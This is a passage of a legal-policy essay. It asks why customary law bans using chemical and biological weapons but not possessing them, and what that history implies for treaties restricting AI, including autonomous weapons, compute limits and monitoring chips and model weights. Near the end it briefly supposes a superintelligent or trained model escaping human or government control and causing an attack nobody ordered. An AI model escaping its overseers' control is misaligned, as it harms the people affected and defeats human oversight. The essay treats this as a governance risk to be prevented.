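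A chemical works in the 1920s was much more like an aircraft factory than a battleship, because it could switch from civilian to military production. A total ban also needs closer monitoring than a partial one. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a limit of zero, because cheating on a total ban would shift the balance of power more.

The CWC fits the model quite well. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party can sometimes do the inspecting and report only whether a state has complied, which is close to what the OPCW does. The BWC fits less well, since states agreed to it without inspectors or any good way to watch each other. Most of them probably felt little temptation to cheat, because they saw little military use for biological weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

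The model is about treaties, so applying it to customary law requires a further argument. A government that fears inspectors has a reason to keep them out even when it has no weapons. Other governments then cannot tell whether it is forgoing weapons or hiding them, so they have little state practice to cite for or against a customary ban on possession.

### Chemistry that looks harmless

Another explanation is that peaceful and military chemistry overlap, which defeated the export ban in 1925. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) develops this idea by comparing 24 weapons technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and industries use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

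A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where arms control almost always fails. They place biotechnology since 1953 there and regard the BWC as a flawed exception. Chemical weapons are a mixed case. Armies keep them apart from most other equipment, so inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the army. But civilian industry uses chemicals widely, and companies pressed for limits on the CWC's inspections to protect their trade secrets. The Geneva Protocol fits the theory well because it restricted only use in battle, the most observable part of chemical and biological warfare.

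An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, cautiously applies the theory to biology. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, which makes inspection hard. But talks on BWC inspections also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

The overlap with peaceful uses helps explain why a possession ban needed such an elaborate treaty. But it can't be the general reason why customary law lacks such a ban, because nuclear warheads and anti-personnel mines have no peaceful use and customary law doesn't ban states from possessing them.

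### Nuclear arsenals in plain view

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the observability argument. Their owners want others to know about them, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Israel declines to confirm that it has any. In 2017 the Federation of American Scientists could estimate that Russia had 7,000 warheads and the United States 6,800, figures that Crawford cites. Use would be even easier to observe. Yet custom bans neither their possession nor all use of them.

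At the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice considered in 1996 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that the old rules against poison and gas already covered these weapons. The judges disagreed because states had understood those rules to mean weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate.

The Court then looked for a customary ban on using nuclear weapons. No state had used one in war since 1945, and supporters of a ban took this as a sign that states thought such use illegal. According to Crawford, the judges found states "profoundly divided" on that question. Several states told the Court that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and nuclear powers had refused to support Assembly resolutions condemning their use. The judges saw a "nascent" belief that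 use was illegal, in tension with "strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

The judges held that the general rules of the law of war apply to nuclear weapons and that using them "seems scarcely reconcilable" with those rules, but they did not conclude that every use must be illegal. They split seven to seven on whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and the Court left that question open on its president's casting vote.

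In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans use, threats, testing, production and possession. None of the nine nuclear powers took part. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. The United States, Britain, India and Pakistan said the treaty did not contribute to customary law. The treaty has bound its parties since January 2021.

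Crawford thinks persistent objectors are hindering a customary ban. But the states most affected, and most of their military allies, reject the rule altogether, so there may be no general practice to create a customary rule from which objectors could be exempt.

The resistance of powerful owners therefore explains the difference between nuclear and chemical weapons much better than visibility does. The United States and the Soviet Union both had large chemical arsenals, but from the late 1960s both supported a ban, and each eventually decided it could do without the weapons. Crawford also credits the long history of rules against poison and gas, which nuclear weapons lack.

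Restrictions on use do not inevitably come before restrictions on possession, and for nuclear weapons the order was reversed. In a treaty signed in 2010, the United States and Russia each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, with inspections, while both kept the right to use nuclear weapons first. A partial limit on possession was easier to agree on than a ban on use.

### A test ban that anyone can police

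Few military activities are easier to detect from abroad than an underground nuclear explosion. The monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected North Korean tests in 2006 and 2017, according to Crawford. The treaty is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and as of 2018 eight of them, including the United States, China and India, had not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

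The test-ban treaty is not in force partly because any of the 44 listed states can block it. A customary ban would not require all of them to ratify, but visible restraint has not clearly produced one either. When Crawford wrote, North Korea was the only state to have announced a test since 1998. Nuclear powers have generally described their restraint as a voluntary moratorium, which avoids admitting a legal duty. Even when good monitoring confirms that a state has stopped testing, it can't establish that the state believed it was legally required to stop.

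### Mines and lasers

Visible victims alone do not seem to be enough to create a customary ban on use. Anti-personnel mines cause obvious injuries, often years after a war, but the Red Cross's list of customary rules does not ban them. It only restricts how armies may lay mines and requires armies to record and clear them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas have never joined the Ottawa treaty, the 1997 ban on mines.

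In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty because they wanted anti-personnel mines to defend themselves against Russia. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Leaving would make little sense if these governments thought customary law banned these mines anyway. A state that left the CWC would gain much less, because it still could not lawfully use gas.

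The case of blinding lasers suggests the opposite. In 1995, states adopted a protocol against using lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on a large scale. There had been hardly any victims and no long series of protests. The Red Cross now lists the ban on use as customary law, though some governments doubted in 2017 that using such lasers was already a crime under customary law. The protocol also forbids transferring the weapons, but not making or keeping them. Vaynman and Volpe note that armies use other lasers for communication and sensors, which would complicate a wider ban.

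| Weapon | Can outsiders usually see stocks? | Can they usually see use? | Does custom ban use in war? | Does custom ban possession? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Not now | Yes, but often not who did it | Yes | No |
| Biological | No | Not reliably | Yes | Arguable |
| Nuclear | Largely | Yes | Not in every circumstance | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | Sometimes | Yes | No, only restricts it | No |
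| Blinding lasers | Not reliably | Usually, from injuries | Probably | No |

Biological weapons are the strongest evidence against the observability argument. An attack can look like a natural outbreak, and states had very few confirmed attacks to condemn while the ban on use was forming. Biological stocks are also harder to find than chemical ones, which implies, on the observability argument, that the case for a customary ban on possession should be weaker for biological weapons than for chemical weapons, but it is stronger.

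### Who keeps the ban on gas, and why

States can also keep or break a rule for reasons that have little to do with outside observers. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of a later book, Morrow (2009) measured how well states kept the laws of war in interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case covers one state's conduct toward one enemy on one of nine subjects, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and his research assistants rated how serious and how frequent the violations were.

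Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 32 per cent high compliance. Compliance was low in 21 per cent, and in 6 per cent the state more or less ignored the rules. Of all the subjects, chemical and biological weapons had the best record and the treatment of civilians had the worst.

The high compliance score for chemical and biological weapons depends partly on how Morrow counted. Morrow scored a state as fully compliant if the specialist histories reported no use. Morrow also assumed that any state could have made such weapons, so even a country with no chemical industry could count as keeping the ban. The data also leave out civil wars, including Syria's. The ranking is probably broadly right, since armies have harmed civilians in far more wars than they have used gas, but the gap may be smaller than it looks.

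Morrow explains the ranking by who is able to break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner or a civilian, but soldiers can't fire gas shells until a commander supplies them, so a government that decides against using gas can enforce that decision. Its enemy is also less likely to mistake one soldier's crime for a change of policy. This explanation is related to observability, but it depends on whether the enemy can infer the government's intentions, not on whether the rest of the world can see the attack.

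Aerial bombing is public and kills huge numbers of people, yet no treaty devoted to it has ever entered into force. In Morrow's data, states still complied better with the rules on bombing than with those on prisoners, probably because pilots and their commanders control the bombs.

The data also suggest that states keep the rules largely because their enemies do. In over 90 per cent of 1,066 cases, the two sides' compliance levels were the same or one step apart. Ratification alone made little difference, but when both sides had ratified a treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations. Morrow found little sign that legal obligation by itself restrained states, except to some extent in democracies. The published version of the chapter, Morrow (2014), in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, still treats the threat of reciprocity as enforcing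 the treaties when self-control fails.

If reciprocity protected the ban on use, then the stockpiles states kept for retaliation also helped protect it for most of the twentieth century. This supports another explanation for why the ban on possession doesn't bind every state, which is that states kept the weapons in case an enemy cheated.

### Stocks that nobody hid

The best test of observability is how governments reacted when other states openly acknowledged having gas. Britain and Germany boasted of their stocks in 1942, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to keep part of theirs, and Syria acknowledged its arsenal in 2012. Other governments knew about these stocks, but hardly any called them illegal.

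Governments more likely kept silent because they wanted their own gas for retaliation, and so could not credibly call another state's gas illegal, than because of ignorance, which can't have been the reason. This explanation works at least until 1991, when the United States gave up its demand to keep a reserve.

Secrecy about chemical weapons is partly a result of the disapproval it is supposed to explain. Britain had no reason to hide its gas in 1942 and a good reason to advertise it, whereas North Korea has never publicly admitted to having any. Admitting to having mustard gas has become much more damaging, although its chemistry has not changed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, a state chooses how visible its weapons are. Observability is therefore a poor starting point for the explanation, because a government may decide whether to hide its stocks based on what it expects others to say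 about them.

Use is often deniable too, as the slow investigations in Syria and the lack of one in Sudan show. This hinders punishment more than it hinders the development of customary law. Governments can declare a gas attack illegal without naming the attacker, as the Security Council did after Halabja and Ghouta, but they generally have to know who owns a stockpile before they can condemn it.

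### How much observability explains

The remaining explanations also account for part of the gap. Lawyers often say that the law of war regulates conduct, while disarmament rests on consent. This distinction explains why the Red Cross study and the Rome Statute cover only use, but it mostly describes the gap. Customary law governs many peacetime matters, such as the breadth of a state's territorial sea, and nothing in principle stops states from extending it to arsenals.

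Another explanation is that use has victims and possession does not. This is harder to separate from observability, because outsiders usually learn of an attack through its victims. It does explain why gas is so readily condemned. But customary law does not ban mines, despite their many victims, and states banned blinding lasers before those weapons had many victims.

Observability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a customary ban, since germ warfare is banned despite being hard to see and nuclear arsenals are lawful even though they are easy to see. But visible attacks do produce evidence of the law. Gas attacks in Ethiopia, China, Iran and Syria gave governments occasions to say what they thought the law was, and lawyers would have much less to cite without those statements. The attacks led to a rule only because no important government was willing to defend them as lawful.

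Up to 1991, the wish to keep chemical weapons for retaliation mostly explains why states accepted a general ban on using them but not on possessing them. That reason has largely gone, but almost every state whose conduct might have shown a customary duty not to possess them, separate from any treaty, has since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Secrecy matters more now than it did in 1942, because none of the few states still outside the convention admits to having chemical weapons.

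## What this implies for a universal ban on some kinds of AI

Some proposals from governments and campaigners would ban a use of artificial intelligence (AI), such as letting a machine choose whom to kill, while others would ban anyone from building certain systems at all. None of the main proposals relies on customary law, but some states would probably not join an AI treaty, just as some did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The history of chemical and biological weapons bans gives some idea of whether customary law would ever bind those states.

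### Autonomous weapons

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The UN and the ICRC want states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people (Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The ICRC wants to prevent both the development and the use of such weapons, but the public warnings are mostly about use. In August 2026 the heads of the two organisations said the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans on their own (The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

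States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which produced the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed negotiating binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers the technology.

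*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from an advocacy group, describes how supporters of a treaty made concessions on the final night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions. Government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will bind anybody. The UN's disarmament chief still called this a "significant achievement", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

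The record on autonomous weapons so far resembles the record on mines more than the record on gas. By 1970 no important government defended using lethal gas first. In contrast, the United States and Russia, which are among the states a ban on autonomous weapons would affect most, openly oppose it while it is still forming. If they continue, they could prevent a customary rule from forming or claim exemption from it as persistent objectors. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows wide support in the UN General Assembly, but votes there cannot create a ban on their own.

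A state can oppose a treaty, however, without claiming a right to the weapon. Russia concedes that the law of war applies, and that law already forbids every state to attack civilians or to use weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. The International Court of Justice applied much the same rules to nuclear weapons in 1996.

Violations may also be hard to recognise. A laboratory can find sarin in a soil sample, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. ABC News reports that activists believe drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones. If another government accused an army of using one, the army could say that a soldier had approved the strike.

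A treaty's ban on use could still become customary law and eventually bind states outside the treaty. Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as governments did for mines in 1997. For the ban to become customary law, those governments would then have to follow the new treaty and condemn violations as illegal, and the military powers would have to stop defending the weapons. For gas, this took about forty years after the Geneva Protocol.

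### Human control over nuclear and military decisions

In November 2024, the White House said that President Biden and China's President Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024).

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second statement is much narrower and would leave out most drone strikes. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.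 relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

Neither government has published a text of the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it will work. This is very weak evidence of customary law. Bessent described what should happen, which could easily be a statement of policy rather than law, like Roosevelt's 1943 promise not to use gas first. A published declaration by all the nuclear powers that the law requires human control would be far better evidence.

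In September 2026 the two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about machines smarter than people. Private contacts may prevent accidents, but they contribute little to customary international law because other states don't hear the complaints and so cannot support them.

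### Proposals to stop systems from being built

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Because the statement is a petition rather than a draft treaty, it does not address enforcement or states that do not join.

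A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples include a ban on a use, giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and one closer to a ban on development, creating AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorisation. The call leaves governments to choose the limits and how to enforce them, and by early December 2026 they had reached no such agreement.

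The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, published a much more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. It would restrict training, the process in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The draft would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit.

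Parties to MIRI's agreement would also have to register even fairly small groups of AI chips and let monitors check how the chips are used. The draft goes further than the Biological Weapons Convention by banning some research.

MIRI's draft deals with non-parties mainly by denying them AI chips and, if that fails, by threatening them. Its clause on "protective actions" applies to both parties and non-parties. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, other states would first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware.

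Such a clause could not make an attack on a non-party lawful, because the UN Charter's limits on force prevail over any other treaty. Parties to MIRI's treaty could promise not to complain about strikes on each other's data centres, though even that would be legally doubtful. A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

### Why custom would probably come too late

The history of weapons bans gives little reason to expect that a ban on developing advanced AI would bind non-parties through customary law. Even the CWC's near-universal membership has not produced a customary ban on possession, and such an AI ban would start with far less support. Most states saw little military use for biological weapons when they accepted the BWC, whereas the leading governments want advanced AI. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese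 models, according to AsiaOne.

Timing is a more serious problem. The ban on using gas grew stronger because other states survived to condemn attacks such as those in Ethiopia, Halabja and Ghouta. MIRI fears that the first superintelligent system could permanently escape human control. If that is right, there may be no second violation and perhaps nobody left to condemn the first, so a rule that needs violations to become binding would come too late.

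This objection is weaker if early violations cause limited harm. A state might exceed a training limit without causing an accident, and other governments could call that illegal. Repeated protests could turn the treaty limit into customary law, but only if outsiders found out about the training and some of the accused states had not joined the treaty.

### What outsiders could see

If nobody could tell when a state broke a ban on developing some kinds of AI, other governments would have little to react to, though visibility alone doesn't decide whether customary law bans something. A large data centre may be easier to find than a chemical store, because it needs a big building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. But from above, a data centre training a banned model looks much like one running models to answer customers' questions. Delegates in 1925 had the same difficulty with factories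 that could make either medicines or war gases.

Inspectors who enter the building could learn more, but they might also learn trade or military secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, this risk can make a deal impossible even when both sides want one. AI also appears to fall in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is spreading through armies and industries. This is an inference from their criteria, and it could be too pessimistic if monitoring equipment checked only the size of a training run.

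Model weights are much harder to monitor than chips because, after training, they are a file that someone can copy and carry across a border. Burning a tonne of mustard gas shrinks a stockpile, whereas deleting one copy of the weights doesn't show that no others remain. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power that a given ability requires, so a limit on computing power that works today might later miss dangerous models. Inspectors can't count algorithms, which may exist only in a researcher's notes or memory.

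*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for AI, begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on the other side's territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from afar, and left underground tests lawful. A comparable bargain on AI would limit the largest training sites and leave smaller ones unrestricted. It would be easier to reach than MIRI's agreement, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a small site could eventually build superintelligence.

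Customary law on AI is also slower to form because private companies lead the field, and only the conduct of states counts directly as state practice. If a company delays a model over safety concerns, that is not evidence that any government considers the model illegal. A government contributes practice when it licenses training, forbids it or protests against another country's failure to do so.

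AI also lacks an old taboo like the one on poison, which made it easier for politicians to condemn gas. Campaigners are trying to create one. Jurist reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and ABC News lists Pope Leo XIV among those calling for quick action. But this language is about machines killing people, and people would find it harder to feel the same disgust at a company that used too many chips to train a model.

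### Could a norm against development form quickly?

A supporter of a development ban could answer that customary law does not need decades to form. The International Law Commission sets no minimum number of years, and few states can train the most advanced models. If those states stopped because they thought the law required it, their practice would count heavily. In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng argued, using outer space as his example, that custom could in principle form almost at once if states agreed on what the law was. States also banned blinding lasers before any army had used them on a large scale.

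These precedents are encouraging only if the leading countries want a ban. In the 1960s both main spacefaring powers supported the basic principles on outer space, whereas the United States and China are racing each other on AI. Few armies depended on blinding lasers, and the protocol still allows states to make and keep them. The Commission's commentary also says there is no such thing as "instant custom", because some practice has to follow the agreement.

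A frightening accident might change governments' minds, much as Iraq's gas attacks made the talks on a chemical weapons treaty more urgent. But those talks still took several more years and produced a treaty that binds only the states that join it. A norm against developing some kinds of AI could form faster than the norm against gas did, but it would be reckless to rely on an accident bad enough to unite governments but mild enough to leave them time to act.

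### Other ways to reach states outside

If custom is unlikely to work in time, supporters of a ban need other ways to restrain non-parties. For chemical weapons, almost universal membership achieved the most, by leading states to destroy nearly all their declared stocks. An AI treaty could begin with fewer members, because so few countries can build the most advanced systems, but it would need the United States and China from the start. States that stayed outside would also be a bigger problem than they are for chemical weapons. North Korea's nerve gas threatens its neighbours, whereas MIRI fears that a single superintelligent system built anywhere could threaten everyone.

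The Security Council has imposed obligations on individual states outside a treaty, but North Korea has not obeyed its order to disarm. The United States, China and Russia could veto any order on AI aimed at themselves or their allies. The Council might more easily copy Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. A similar resolution could require all governments to license large training runs by companies. It would cover the private firms that lead the field, including those in states outside a treaty, but probably not government laboratories.

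Trade limits probably helped bring states into the CWC. They may work better for AI than for chemicals because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The United States already limits which chips China may buy. In November 2026 it also restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to AsiaOne. A treaty would need to restrict such rentals too, since a non-party could otherwise train its model on chips rented abroad.

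But the American chip limits are part of a competition, and the United States does not limit itself in the same way. The gas export ban proposed in 1925 met the same objection, which the CWC resolved by requiring exporters to disarm too. Denying a country supplies can also push it to make its own. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought China's chips were many years behind.

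National courts have imprisoned people for making ricin and for supplying Iraq's mustard gas programme. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise prosecute their own citizens for helping a non-party train a banned model. The offence might be easier to define than possession of a chemical weapon, because a limit on the arithmetic operations used in training does not depend on anyone's purpose. But legislators would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, and foreign officials could still claim immunity.

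In Syria, the threat of airstrikes helped remove most of the chemical arsenal, but the later strikes, which most lawyers thought illegal, did not clearly stop the chemical attacks. Destroying a data centre with missiles would leave any copies of the model's weights elsewhere intact. Striking a nuclear-armed country to prevent a training run could start the kind of catastrophe the ban was meant to avert.

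### A non-party trains a banned model

Suppose MIRI's agreement is in force, the United States and China have joined, and a third state has not. That state buys chips through a company in a member country, trains a model well above the limit and later uses it in an attack.

The sale breaks rules that bind the seller but not the buyer, which never agreed to them. The member country must stop the company and could punish its managers under national law.

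Training the model would not violate the agreement either, since the state is not a party. There is also no customary ban. Under the default rule from *Nicaragua*, states are free to arm themselves, and a general-purpose AI model may not count as an armament. Other states could refuse to trade with the state or ask the Security Council for an order. If they bombed the data centre, they would probably break the UN Charter, unless they could show that the model was part of an attack that had begun or was about to begin.

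The law that applies to an attack depends on how the state uses the model. If its army lets the model choose human targets for drones, no specific ban yet applies, but the army must still distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid disproportionate harm. If scientists use the model to design a germ and the army releases it in a war, the release violates the customary ban on biological weapons. If the state uses the model to shut down a neighbour's power stations in peacetime, governments would argue about whether the damage was serious enough to count as a use of force.

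A court with jurisdiction could try the commanders for attacking civilians, whatever technology they used. Engineers could be guilty as accomplices if they knew what the army intended. Courts used the same reasoning to convict Bruno Tesch over Zyklon B and Frans van Anraat over Iraq's mustard gas. Nobody could face trial under international law just for training the model.

The law is weakest if a model escapes a government's control and causes damage in an attack the government never ordered. A ban on use might not apply, because nobody chose to use the model against anyone. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries. A lawyer could argue that a similar duty of care covers dangerous AI training and binds every state. No court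 has decided that question, and governments would probably bring such a case only after the damage was done.
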